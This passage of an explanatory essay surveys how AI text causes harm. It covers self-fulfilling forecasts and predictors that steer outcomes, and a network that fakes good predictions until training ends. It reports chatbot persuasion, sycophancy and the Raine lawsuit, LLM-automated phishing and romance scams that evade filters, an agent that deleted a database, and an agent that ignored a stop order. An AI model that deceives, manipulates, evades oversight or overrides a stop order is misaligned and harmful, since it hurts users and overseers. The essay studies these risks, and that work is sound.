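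| By rewarding or selecting models for their score after publication | Those that the forecast itself helped to cause | 99% |
| Only on forecasts that stay hidden until the outcome is known | Those that no reader of the forecast could affect | 10% |

Retraining is the least obvious case. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a model performatively stable if it is the best possible predictor of the outcomes that result from its own use. The 10% and 99% forecasts are both stable, so retraining on the results won't change either. Somewhere between them is a tipping point. Retraining moves a forecast up or down depending on which side of that point it starts, and the lower loss at 99% doesn't affect the direction. If a forecast of 40% leads to runs 25% of the time, the retrained model will forecast 25%, and further rounds will lower it towards 10%. If a forecast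 of 60% leads to runs 80% of the time, retraining will raise it towards 99%.

Selecting models by their score after publication is different. It minimizes what Perdomo and colleagues call the performative risk:

PR(θ) = E over outcomes Z from D(θ) [ ℓ(Z; θ) ]

Here ℓ is the loss and D(θ) is the distribution of outcomes that results from using the model with parameters θ. Because θ affects both, a model can reduce its risk by predicting better or by making the outcomes easier to predict.

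Perdomo and colleagues show the difference with a biased coin whose odds shift slightly towards whatever the model forecasts. With a built-in bias of 0.2 and an influence of 0.2 (in their notation), retraining settles on a forecast of 75% heads, which matches how often the coin then lands heads. The forecast with the lowest performative risk is 83%, although the coin then lands heads only 77% of the time. Exaggerating moves the forecast away from the coin's true odds, but it also makes the coin more lopsided and so easier to predict. A forecaster selected purely for its live score can therefore end up both miscalibrated and steering the outcomes it predicts.

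They also prove that if the loss function is suitably bowl-shaped and outcomes respond only weakly to the model, retraining converges to a stable point with close to the lowest achievable risk. In a bank run, outcomes respond too strongly to meet the second condition. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example in which retraining converges to the point with the highest performative risk, which is further evidence that feedback alone doesn't make retraining a search for predictable outcomes.

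Readers can't use a good track record to tell these cases apart. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows how to construct predictors that actively shape outcomes, yet whose predictions no efficient test can distinguish from what really happens. Depositors who lost their savings after a forecaster gave their bank a 99% chance of failing would have a legitimate complaint, even though the forecaster's record would look excellent.

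### Oracles, and hiding the answer

Researchers have mostly discussed this problem in terms of oracles, AI systems that only answer questions. An oracle was supposed to be safer than an agent because it takes no other action. But when there are several forecasts that would each come true if the oracle gave it, something must determine which one it gives. Hudson and Treutlein note that asking the oracle to choose the one best for humanity brings back the problem of giving a machine the right goals, which oracles were meant to avoid.

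The hidden forecasts in the table come from a proposal called the counterfactual oracle. A random device hides a small share of the model's forecasts until the outcome is known, and training uses only those cases. The model therefore learns to make each forecast as if nobody will read it.

Hudson and Treutlein find gaps in the approach of having an oracle predict a world where its answer stays hidden. Operators who want an answer may reword the question and ask again, so that a supposedly hidden forecast leaks into the world. Two oracles can also undo each other's protection. Suppose OpenAI and DeepMind each ask one about semiconductor prices. Each oracle predicts a world in which its own answer stays hidden but people read the other's, and the only mutually consistent pairs of answers may again be self-fulfilling.

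A predictor could steer its readers without recognising itself. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren't Always About Self-Awareness* describes a hypothetical predictor that knows only that some machine exists whose forecasts always seem to come true. To predict the future, it must work out what that machine will forecast, how people will respond, what the machine would forecast given that response, and so on until the answer stops changing.

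### When outputs feed back into inputs

In 2019 the AI safety researcher Steve Byrnes described how a model trained only to predict the next word could come to steer its readers. In his example, someone asks a model to complete "A promising, under-explored solar cell material is", and then gives it journal articles about whatever material it names. The candidate answers are pyrite and hematite, and the model has learned that articles about pyrite tend to be confusing and hard to predict, while those about hematite are clear. If it picks the answer that forms the most coherent whole with the text it predicts will follow, it may answer "hematite". It would then be choosing its answer partly for the effect on its own future input.

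A commenter replied that this would be a mistake in probability. If naming pyrite leads to confusing articles, a consistent predictor should expect confusing articles, not lower its estimate for pyrite. Byrnes accepted the logic but doubted that real systems would always follow it, since people make the same mistake.

Whether the output favors words that make later text easier to predict depends partly on how the surrounding program turns the model's probabilities into text. Suppose the model gives "pyrite" a probability of 60% and "hematite" 40%, and the most likely article has a probability of 1 in 1,000 after "pyrite" and 1 in 100 after "hematite". A program that searches for the most probable complete text compares 0.0006 with 0.004 and chooses "hematite". A program that samples one token at a time still writes "pyrite" 60% of the time. Chatbots ordinarily sample, so Byrnes's effect would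 have to come from the model itself. Training on fixed text discourages this, because favoring "hematite" to make later words easier to predict makes the prediction of the current word less accurate.

Demski's story from the same year about a forecasting machine, *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic*, connects the problem with inner optimizers, which are parts of a trained system that pursue their own goals. In the discussion that followed, people also distinguished between searching for a self-fulfilling forecast and drifting into one. A machine that keeps learning from a world where people read its forecasts can drift into one over many rounds, as in the bank example. If it also learns to anticipate that drift, it may go straight to the forecast it would have drifted to, which blurs the distinction.

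According to *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023), a very capable predictor that chose among self-fulfilling predictions for accuracy would favor highly predictable worlds. That could mean worlds in which people are dead, since dead people are easier to predict than living ones. The paper doesn't assume that models will generally maximize accuracy in this way, only that it is plausible and would be dangerous. The only reason anyone has given to expect it from a base model trained on fixed text is that training doesn't rule it out. There is much stronger reason to expect it from a model that people keep retraining or selecting by its results in the world.

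### Predicting a dangerous author

Hubinger and colleagues raise another problem, which would remain even if a predictor were perfectly myopic. To continue a text, a predictor has to infer what sort of author is likely to have written it. If the opening lines look like a fraudster's letter, the most accurate continuation is more of the fraud. The victim would then read the same words a fraudster would have written, even though the predictor has no goal of taking the victim's money.

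Their main concern is authors that are AI systems. When they gave GPT-3.5 the title "The future of AI", it wrote an essay that ended with an attribution to "an AI writer", though they caution that the model's post-training may have contributed to this. They argue that as AI improves, it becomes more reasonable for a model to infer that an AI wrote a given text. They compare this to chess, where an exceptionally strong game in 1990 was most likely played by two great human players, but by 2022 was almost certainly played by a machine.

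Suppose someone asks a future predictor for a complete solution to a problem that no human researcher has been able to solve. The predictor may calculate that such a document is more likely to come from a powerful AI with its own aims than from a human, and that AI might have written it to manipulate its readers. The predictor's best guess at the document could therefore be dangerous even if the predictor is no smarter than a person. Hubinger and colleagues compare such a predictor to a human researcher trying their hardest to do what a malicious superintelligence would do, whose advice nobody should trust.

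They suggest several precautions, such as describing a world in which AI development has stalled, which makes a human author more plausible, or not asking for more than people could produce. They still consider careful use of predictors the safest known way to get human-level and slightly superhuman work out of language models. But this safety comes from choosing whom to predict, not from the predictor's lack of motive. Even if the predictor has no stake in the outcome, its text can still steer readers.

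### The defence from imitation

Cohen and Hutter argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that an advanced system that has learned to imitate people would probably not cause human extinction. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few people with such control would accept human extinction. A system that took control and let everyone die would therefore be a very poor imitation of a human, and the better the system imitates, the less likely this outcome becomes. Cohen and Hutter also answer six counterarguments, most of which involve some part of the imitator taking over its behaviour.

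Yudkowsky argues that predicting well sometimes requires deciding what to think about, and that these decisions serve the goal of an accurate prediction. Since most goals are easier to achieve with control over the world's resources, he concludes that whatever part of the system directs its attention will try to gain that control.

Cohen and Hutter reply that a part like this needs some model of what its actions do. The model could be a simple one in which its choices affect only the current calculation, which ends when the prediction comes out, or a more complicated one in which they affect a computer on Earth and, through it, everything else. During training, its choices never had a visible effect outside the calculation before it ended. The simple model explains all of that experience, so by Occam's razor the part has little reason to adopt the complicated one. They argue that knowing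 a great deal about Earth doesn't change this, because facts about the planet don't include a rule for what would happen there if the part chose differently.

Another argument draws on a story by the writer Gwern Branwen, in which an imitator comes to treat its recent output as the early chapters of a tale about a superintelligent AI. It continues the tale as such tales usually go, and so takes over the world. Cohen and Hutter answer that the imitator is imitating a human author, who doesn't know how to take over the world. Human authors can describe a takeover in a story, but the steps wouldn't work in reality, even if someone connected the manuscript to the internet.

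Both replies are persuasive for a system that learns only from human behaviour and stays close to it. The reply about the story assumes that there are no capable AI authors to imitate, which Hubinger and colleagues expect to stop being true as AI-written text accumulates. Close imitation also depends on how people run the model. The chess models outplayed the humans in their training data when researchers turned the sampling temperature down, so that the models' moves no longer followed the human pattern. The comparison is also between one imitator and one human, which leaves open what a million fast copies could do together.

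Cohen and Hutter also claim only that imitators probably won't cause extinction. Plenty of humans have lied, blackmailed and committed fraud, and a faithful imitation of them would do the same. Their argument supports the weakest of the three conclusions people draw about language models, that there will be no catastrophe, but not the claim that a predictor is harmless. They are less sure of their answer to a further argument, that a part of the network with its own goals might fake good predictions until training ends, because their answer depends on the network's design.

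### The Scientist AI argument

A more ambitious defence tries to design a predictor that has no stake in outcomes. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun, leads a project to build what he calls a Scientist AI, introduced in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, July 2026) gives a formal argument that the Scientist AI's central component would be safe.

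An ordinary language model learns from "the Earth is flat" in the same way as from any other sentence. In their training data, Bengio and colleagues would instead record that the claim appeared on a certain website in 2025, and would state only measurements, proofs and the results of computations as fact. The predictor would then estimate the probability that a statement is true, given all these records. A threat or a sales pitch would be evidence about its author rather than text to continue, which directly addresses the problem of dangerous authors.

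Training must also be "consequence-invariant", meaning that it never rewards, penalizes or selects a predictor because of what its answers would cause. The predictor may forecast the effects of its own answers, but what happens after release can enter training only as new records for a later run.

Bengio and colleagues illustrate the idea with a marker that moves one step left or right each turn. Any forecast between 25% and 75% that it will move right comes true at exactly that rate, so a predictor could steer the marker to a particular spot, say five steps to the right, by always forecasting that a move in that direction is more likely. But the data treat left and right alike, so a consequence-invariant predictor must pull the marker just as strongly towards the spot five steps to the left. They acknowledge that this symmetry doesn't stop the predictor from pulling the marker towards the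 middle.

For self-fulfilling forecasts, they require a published probability q to satisfy

q = Q(y | x, do(publish q))

where Q is the predictor's estimate that y is true given x, and "do" means that it takes the effect of publishing into account. In the bank example, 10% and 99% both pass. A separate program, written by people and open to inspection, then chooses between them by explicit rules, such as preferring the forecast with the lower risk of harm. It can also withhold the answer if releasing it would raise the predicted risk of a specified harm too far. Somebody still has to decide which future to bring about, but the decision is now in code that people can read.

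The safety theorem concerns the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor anyway, one that would cause serious harm in spite of these checks:

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R

When possible predictors are grouped by training loss, R is the largest share of dangerous ones in any group before training starts. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were a thousand, the chance of getting a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

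The proof is a few lines of algebra, so the strength of the argument depends on whether C and R are small. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because a serious harm would need many coordinated mistakes. In their example, a predictor checks a mental-health chatbot's replies, and serious harm would require it to misjudge 100 critical replies for each of 100 users. If each mistake independently had a 1% chance, the chance of all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

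They stress that the theorem doesn't assume independence, because mistakes in trained networks often have a common cause. A predictor that had wrongly learned that a certain style of reply is harmless could make all 10,000 mistakes at once. Training might well produce such an error, and the mistakes would need no coordination. They expect C to be small because training contains no signal that points towards harm. This makes deliberate steering unlikely but is weaker protection against a shared error. They concede that nobody can directly compute either number in practice, and that testing could show that a proposed value of R is too low but couldn't prove it right.

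They also discuss the objection that a network might hold beliefs it never expresses in statements people can check, a problem they consider only partly solved. The theorem does not cover deliberately slanted data, misuse by humans, harm from honest, uncoordinated mistakes, or the safety of any agent built around the predictor.

### Whether deployed models meet the conditions

Scientist AI is still a design. Bengio and colleagues specify what the step that labels claims and facts must achieve, but they give no finished method for doing it. They also rule out starting from an existing language model, except as an experiment, so the argument doesn't automatically apply to the models companies sell today.

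A base model comes closest to meeting the conditions. Its data are fixed within a single training run, and nothing rewards it for influencing anyone. But the raw text it learns from includes threats and sales pitches, so it continues those too. Its successors will also train on web pages that earlier models wrote or influenced. This resembles the retraining case in the bank example, and the models may drift into self-fulfilling patterns, though nothing pushes them towards the most predictable ones.

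Commercial chatbots are further from being pure predictors. Post-training on people's preferences rewards a model for having an effect on readers, which is to win their approval. Bengio and colleagues single out this kind of training as a source of pressure to steer, and Cohen and Hutter explicitly exclude reinforcement learning agents from their defence. A company that gave up such training could still bring the pressure back by comparing several versions of a model after release and keeping the one with the best results. The conditions for Scientist AI also forbid such selection.

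## How generated text harms people who read it

An accountant gets an email that seems to come from the head of the company and asks for an urgent payment to a new supplier. The accountant sends the money. The premise that text changes nothing until a human chooses to act on it implies that the email did no harm, because the email itself moved no money and the accountant could have phoned to check.

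But the accountant wouldn't have paid without the email, so by the ordinary test of causation, the email was a cause of the loss. The accountant's decision to pay was also a cause, but a loss can have more than one. Fraud always works this way, by getting the victim to hand over the money. Noah Smith's example of a launch officer who asks a chatbot whether to start a nuclear war doesn't cover this kind of case, because the officer knows he is consulting a chatbot.

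The premise does get something right. Since a person has to act, a given text harms only some of its readers, and its effect is a change in probability:

effect = P(act | text) − P(act | no text)

Researchers can estimate this difference by choosing at random who reads the text and comparing those who read it with those who don't. They have done so for political opinions, donations, conspiracy theories and fraudulent emails.

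### Informing, persuading, deceiving and manipulating

Text informs readers when it gives them true and relevant information. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) defines persuasion as altering someone's belief, position or opinion. The word also covers getting someone to act. Text deceives when it produces a false belief, and it manipulates when it exploits a weakness in the reader's judgement, such as loneliness or panic, rather than giving reasons.

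The definitions of deception and manipulation used here do not require intent, because they describe what happens to the reader, who loses the same amount of money whether or not anyone intended it. Many writers would add intent as a requirement.

One message can do several of these things. The accountant's email deceives about its sender, manipulates through urgency and persuades the accountant to pay, though everything it mentions about the supplier may be true. Checking individual facts therefore isn't enough to show that a text is harmless. *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) quotes David Rand, a senior author of several of the experiments below, as saying that arguments built on accurate claims can still mislead by omission.

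### What the persuasion experiments measured

Most of this research concerns politics. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had British adults discuss one of 707 political issues with one of 19 language models. The researchers told the model which side to argue for. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. They were compared with people who had no such conversation. A conversation with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, moved people 41% further than a 200-word persuasive message by the same model.

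Waldron describes experiments in which Lin and colleagues studied real elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. They randomly assigned each participant to a chatbot that promoted one of two leading candidates.

Neither project shows whether a person would have done as well. Salvi and colleagues matched Americans with either GPT-4 or another person for a ten-minute debate. In some debates, the opponent received basic facts about the participant, such as age, education and political affiliation. When GPT-4 had those facts, the odds that participants would end up closer to their opponent's view were 81% higher than with a human opponent who lacked them. When the two weren't equally persuasive, GPT-4 was more persuasive 64% of the time. The 81% estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 26% to 161%. Without the personal facts, GPT-4 had no clear advantage.

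Those human opponents were ordinary survey participants. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested newer models against much stronger opponents. They found talented amateurs through a four-round tournament, and recruited professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Participants didn't know whether they were talking to a person or a machine.

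| Study | People persuaded | Comparison | Immediate effect | Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025, British political issues | 76,977 | People who had no persuasive conversation | 9.4 points on average | 36–42% of GPT-4o's effect after one month |
| Lin and colleagues, 2025, elections | 2,306 in the US, 1,530 in Canada, 2,118 in Poland | Participants' own earlier views, with the chatbot's side chosen at random | Opponents moved 3.9 points towards Harris or 1.5 towards Trump in the US, and about 10 points in Canada and Poland | About a third after one month in the US |
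| Salvi and colleagues, 2025, debates | 900 participants in all | Human opponents | Odds of moving towards the opponent's view up 81% with personal facts, no clear difference without them | No follow-up reported |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026, expert persuaders | 6,923, including a donation experiment | Human persuaders, and a chat about a neutral topic | About 13 points for AI, 4.7 to 9.7 for the groups of humans | 1.9 points for AI after 5 to 10 months, no detectable effect for humans |

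In the last study, researchers also made 318 estimates of individual human persuaders' ability, and none exceeded the average for AI. Among participants who began by opposing the position, 48% of those who talked to a model ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to a human, depending on the group of persuaders.

### Why the models did so well

The models' main advantage was the amount of material they could produce. In the 2025 experiments, models told to argue with facts and evidence moved people 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Storytelling and appeals to the reader's moral values were less persuasive than facts. Across the instructions, each additional factual claim was associated with another 0.3 points of persuasion.

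The study of expert persuaders tested this more directly. An elite debater took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the models produced 294 words in under a second. When the researchers made the models reply at the debaters' length and speed, the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12, and the models became as persuasive as the debaters, who had by then been coached.

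That coaching let the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. They improved by only one point, which could be chance. A person can learn what the AI would write but can't type it fast enough.

Researchers disagree about whether tailoring arguments to the individual makes them more persuasive. GPT-4's clear advantage in the debates came from tailoring, but in the much larger 2025 experiments tailoring added only 0.4 points. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) also found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. One possible explanation is that Salvi and colleagues told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage of the debates. Because it couldn't win by writing at length, choosing the right argument for the reader may have mattered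 more.

### What happened to accuracy

Hackenburg and colleagues had a model with web access check 466,769 claims from the 2025 conversations, and compared a sample of its ratings with those of professional fact-checkers. The model rated 81% of the claims as accurate. But the methods that made models more persuasive usually made their claims less accurate. When the researchers told one version of GPT-4o to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions.

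The researchers also estimated the effect of combining the most persuasive model, training and instructions. Such a system would move people by about 16 points, and by 26 points if they had disagreed at the start. It would make 22.1 claims per conversation, 29.7% of them inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims and 16% for the average setup. A reader would therefore see between six and seven false claims in one conversation, up from about one.

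The false claims seem to be a by-product. When the researchers told a model to make things up, it made slightly more false claims but was no more persuasive. Rand says in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* that a model that has to give many facts eventually runs out of good ones. Readers don't notice the false claims. In the 2026 study, the share of a persuader's claims that were false was almost unrelated to whether participants thought their partner had lied (a correlation of 0.05).

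A model can therefore deceive readers without being asked to. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested what happens when someone does ask. They had Americans name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then randomly assigned them to a model instructed to argue for or against it. In the first experiment, which used a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards, arguing for the theory raised belief by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale, and arguing against it lowered belief by 12.1. The standard version of GPT-4o, with its safeguards in place, raised and lowered belief by about as much as the version without them.

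Participants rated the model that promoted conspiracy theories as more informative and more collaborative than the one that debunked them. This may be partly because the first model's replies supported something the participants already half believed.

The same experiments give some grounds for optimism. Debunking shifted the beliefs of 16% of people by at least 40 points, compared with 7% when the model promoted the theory. When a second conversation corrected the false claims, belief dropped below where it had started. Telling the model to use only accurate arguments cut the increase in belief to 4.6 points, and a newer model, GPT-5.2, almost always refused to promote a conspiracy theory. Companies can therefore prevent much of this harm, but not when someone uses a model without safeguards.

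### The case for doubting these effects

A sceptic can accept every number above and still think persuasive chatbots are a minor danger. Most of the effect fades. In the 2026 study, the models' effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 by the time the researchers contacted people again, about ten months later for most. The original conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes. If one voter in a hundred had a conversation like that, average opinion would move by about 0.13 points at first and 0.02 points in the long run.

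The participants were also unusually attentive, because researchers paid them. Few people would discuss housing policy with an unfamiliar chatbot for fifteen minutes without being paid. In the election experiments, participants also knew that the chatbot would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025). Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, add that many other messages compete for people's attention outside the laboratory. They still take the results seriously, because political advertising moves vote choices by less than one percentage point.

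People also resist persuasion. Salvi and colleagues found no statistically clear advantage for GPT-4 on the topics where opinions were strongest, and in most of their debates people became more committed to the position they had to defend. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports that ChatGPT was less effective at correcting misconceptions about economics when people saw it as politically biased.

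Finally, someone who changes an answer in a survey doesn't necessarily act differently. The Star's *Studies* (2025) reports that Rand told the news agency AFP that about one in ten participants in Canada and Poland, and one in 25 in the US, switched the candidate they intended to vote for. He added that intending to vote for a candidate isn't the same as doing so.

In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had models urge 14,779 British adults to support one of eight real petitions. To count as having signed, a participant had to go to a separate website, enter a name and email address, and agree to receive messages from the organisation. The persuasive conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another, compared with conversations about something neutral.

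The researchers measured people's actions directly and found that the chatbot changed those as well as opinions. The sceptics were still right that opinions are a poor guide to behaviour. The versions of the chatbot that changed opinions most were not the ones that won the most signatures (the correlation was 0.05 in the first experiment). Arguing with facts was the best way to change minds but the worst of eight strategies for getting people to sign. The signatures also came mainly from people who had already sympathized with the cause.

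The result was similar for donations. In the last experiment with expert persuaders, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased the average gift by 6.6 pence compared with a neutral conversation, and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence. When participants received a new bonus about four and a half months later, neither effect was detectable.

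Together, these objections are a strong reason to doubt that chatbots will soon convert whole electorates, but they are much weaker for fraud. A fraudster needs the victim to believe the message only until the payment goes through, not for ten months. The fraud may also be profitable even if only one person in a thousand falls for it.

### Fraud by email and by friendship

Phishing means sending a deceptive message to get someone to click a harmful link, reveal a password or send money. In spear phishing, the attacker first researches the target. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) automated the whole process in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*. Their program searched the web for information about a person, wrote a profile of their work and interests, used it to write a personalized email and recorded whether the person clicked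 the link. The profiles were accurate and useful for 88% of the targets.

In one phishing study, researchers randomly divided 101 people, most of them students or others connected with universities, into four groups. Of those who received an ordinary phishing email, 12% clicked the link. The rate was 54% for emails written by human experts, 54% for emails written by a language model in a fully automated process, and 56% for automated emails that a person had revised.

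With about 25 people in each group, a rate of 54% has a margin of error of roughly 20 points, so the study can't show that the program and the experts did exactly equally well. The gap between 12% and 54% is unlikely to be due to chance. The comparison with experts was slightly uneven, because they wrote one email for their whole group while the program wrote a different one for each person.

Participants had also signed up to receive marketing emails, which may have made them more likely to click, and clicking does not by itself cause a loss. *Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models* (2024) measured clicks in a large organisation and also counted how many people entered data afterwards. Overall, emails written by a language model and by humans were about equally effective.

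Language models can help defenders too. In a separate test by Heiding and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had also written the automated emails, recognised 97% of 363 phishing emails. It raised no false alarms, but the test included only 18 legitimate emails.

In a romance-baiting scam, someone spends weeks messaging a victim to build a friendship or romance, then introduces a fake cryptocurrency investment. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 people from inside these operations, most of whom were trafficking victims forced to work in guarded compounds in Southeast Asia. In one division of about 300 people, 87% of the staff did nothing but find targets and win their trust, working from scripts. The interviews showed that scam organizations already use language models widely.

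The researchers tested whether a model could do this work alone by having 22 people exchange messages for a week with two partners, a human operator and a language model. The participants believed that both were human. They trusted the model more, and 46% complied with its request, compared with 18% for the human operator's. The sample is small, and the result concerns winning trust rather than taking money, which senior staff handle in real scams.

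The researchers also ran romance-baiting conversations through three popular safety filters, which detected none of them. The researchers think the filters missed these conversations because each message looks like ordinary kindness. The harm comes from the purpose of the whole conversation, which a filter can't detect from any one sentence.

### Why low cost matters more than skill

Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher, argues in *Machines of Ruthless Efficiency* (Carlini, 2025) that a model can be dangerous without being better than the best human fraudster. High costs have protected most people from spear phishing. Someone has to spend hours or days researching each victim, which costs hundreds of dollars and pays off only for valuable targets. A model can do the research and hold long conversations for a tiny fraction of that cost, without the reluctance a person might feel about robbing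 pensioners.

The table below makes a rough comparison from published figures. *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023) estimates that ordinary phishing costs $0.25 and fully automated spear phishing costs $0.34, which the table treats as costs per target. The table also uses $200 as a low reading of Carlini's "hundreds of dollars" and takes click rates from Heiding and colleagues. The attacker breaks even when the average loss per victim is c/(r × s), where c is the cost per target, r is the share of targets who click, and s is the share of clickers who lose money. The last column assumes that s is 1%.

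| Method | Cost per target | Click rate | Cost per click | Average loss needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same email to everyone | $0.25 | 12% | $2.08 | $208 |
| Automated spear phishing | $0.34 | 54% | $0.63 | $63 |
| Spear phishing researched by hand | $200 | 54% | $370 | about $37,000 |

On these figures, an attacker who researches targets by hand has to look for people who might lose tens of thousands of dollars. Automation makes it worthwhile to send a personalized message to almost anyone with a bank account.

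The exact amounts are unreliable because they combine different studies, and university students are not typical targets. The comparison with mass email is especially uncertain, since mass email would be the cheaper way to get a click if it cost less than about 8 cents per target. The gap between automated and manual research is much more reliable, because it would remain even if the estimates were off by a factor of 100. In their own economic analysis, Heiding and colleagues conclude that AI can make phishing up to 50 times more profitable when the attacker has enough targets to recover the cost of building the system.

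Carlini also expects criminals to train models on their successes, just as companies train chatbots on users' preferences. A similar method worked in the 2025 political experiments. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a second model to predict which replies would change people's minds, then used it to pick the best of at least 12 candidates at each turn. This raised the effect of a small model that anyone can download from about 6 points to about 9, roughly matching a version of GPT-4o. People who run such a model on their own computers don't have to get past a company's safeguards.

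A language model's ability to read is as useful to criminals as its ability to write. Few people's private files were worth a blackmailer's time when a human had to read them. *Are large language models worth it?* (Carlini, 2025) describes malicious software that uses a model to search all the files on a victim's computer for evidence of an affair or a lie on a CV, then write a blackmail letter based on what it finds. Carlini says that criminals have begun to do this.

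### Chatbots and vulnerable users

Every fraud described so far involved a criminal, which is consistent with the claim that language models do no harm without a human wrongdoer. Harm to a chatbot's own users is harder to reconcile with that claim, because it may happen without anyone intending it.

Commercial chatbots tend to agree with users and tell them what they want to hear, which is called sycophancy. Training that rewards a model for winning people's approval can encourage this. In 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that praised users and endorsed almost anything they proposed, then withdrew it within days. Most people found this funny or annoying, but such agreement can be dangerous for someone who is in despair or losing touch with reality.

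Later that year the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had killed himself in April, sued OpenAI. Carlini, who works for OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, quotes from their complaint. Adam's parents allege that when he wrote that he wanted someone to discover his plan and stop him, ChatGPT told him to keep the evidence hidden. They also allege that ChatGPT offered to help him write a note to them and kept discussing his method on the day he died. By November 2025, people had filed seven more suits with similar allegations.

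Some of what has been alleged has not been established. After the Raine family sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its chatbot could fail in this way, and said that it responded safely in almost all such conversations. Even if both statements are true, many people could be harmed. If a chatbot held a hundred million conversations a day and failed in one in a million, it would fail a hundred times a day.

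It is much harder to show that anyone died because of ChatGPT's replies. Nobody can randomly assign suicidal teenagers to a chatbot, and some people who die after talking to one about suicide would have died anyway. Others may be alive because a chatbot told them to get help, and they don't appear in lawsuits. But the Raine case depends on whether Adam would have lived if the replies had been different, not on the average effect of chatbots, and a message urging him to hide a cry for help is a plausible reason why nobody stopped him.

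If the allegations are true, the only person giving ChatGPT instructions was the one who died. Someone who holds that language models do no harm without a human wrongdoer would then have to say that the wrongdoer was someone at OpenAI, where people were at worst careless.

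## How generated text acts through computers and machines

If a program with the right permissions sends a database the text `DELETE FROM customers;`, the database erases every customer record, whether a person or a language model wrote the command. The accountant who gets a fraudulent email can phone the company before paying, but the database doesn't check whether the request is legitimate. Much of a modern company runs on text like this. Programmers write software as text, administrators control servers by typing commands, and banks pay each other by exchanging messages in fixed formats.

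So text can change things without a human choosing to act on it. Defenders of the premise need the narrower claim that a human always has to act before a machine executes a language model's output. This was nearly true of ChatGPT in 2022, when users had to copy any code it wrote and run it themselves. Agents run much of their code without the user's involvement.

### One turn of an agent's loop

*What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* (Rescorla, 2026) explains the loop with the example of a user asking an agent to book a meeting with Alice and Bob.

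1. An ordinary program around the model, called the wrapper, sends the model the request, along with a list of tools and a description of each.
2. The model generates a piece of text in a special format. It names a tool, `check_availability`, and the two people.
3. The wrapper recognizes the format, looks up the calendars and adds the free times to the text. It doesn't notify the user.
4. The wrapper runs the model again on the longer text. This time the model generates a call to `make_invitation` with a time when both are free.
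5. The wrapper creates the meeting and runs the model once more. The model generates a normal sentence that says the meeting is booked, and the wrapper shows it to the user.

The user reads only that last sentence, after the invitation is already in two calendars. The model only produced tokens at every step, and the wrapper turned some of them into actions. As Rescorla points out, a harmful tool call is therefore the same kind of failure as a bad answer in a chat, except that the text goes to a tool instead of a reader.

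In this loop, a model can usually work out how to use a tool from the written description that comes with it. An engineer who wants an agent to make payments has to write the payment code and describe it in a paragraph or so, but doesn't have to retrain the model. This answers Noah Smith's 2023 claim that language models couldn't deal with a banking system unless engineers built and trained them for exactly that.

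AI agents can do damage without any attacker. Lambert (2026), in *Ensuring proper AI security controls*, recounts a company founder's report from April 2026 that a coding agent had deleted the company's production database and all its backups with a single call to a cloud provider. Two months earlier, an agent began deleting the emails of Summer Yue, who works on AI at Meta, and continued after she told it to stop.

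### Where a person approves and where nobody does

Many agents ask permission for some actions. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. By default, Codex can read files, edit those in a chosen folder and run commands under the same limits without asking. It needs the user's approval for anything else, such as most network connections. In Full Access mode it never needs approval. In April 2026 OpenAI added a third mode, Auto-review, in which a second model approves or refuses the actions that would otherwise need the user's approval.

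OpenAI illustrates this with 10,000 actions from its own use of Codex. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox, where actions don't need individual approval even in the default mode. A user in that mode would have had to approve the other 720. With Auto-review, the second model approved 713 of them and refused 7. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three, so a person had to decide on 3 of the 10,000 actions.

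A person who approves hundreds of requests doesn't read them all carefully. This weakens the fair reply, open to a defender of the premise, that the 720 actions are the ones that matter because the sandbox contains the rest. Trębacz and colleagues report that users approve commands they don't fully understand, partly from fatigue. A sizable minority of OpenAI's own users had told Codex to allow every command that begins with "python", which covers almost anything a program can do. Others switch to Full Access to stop the interruptions.

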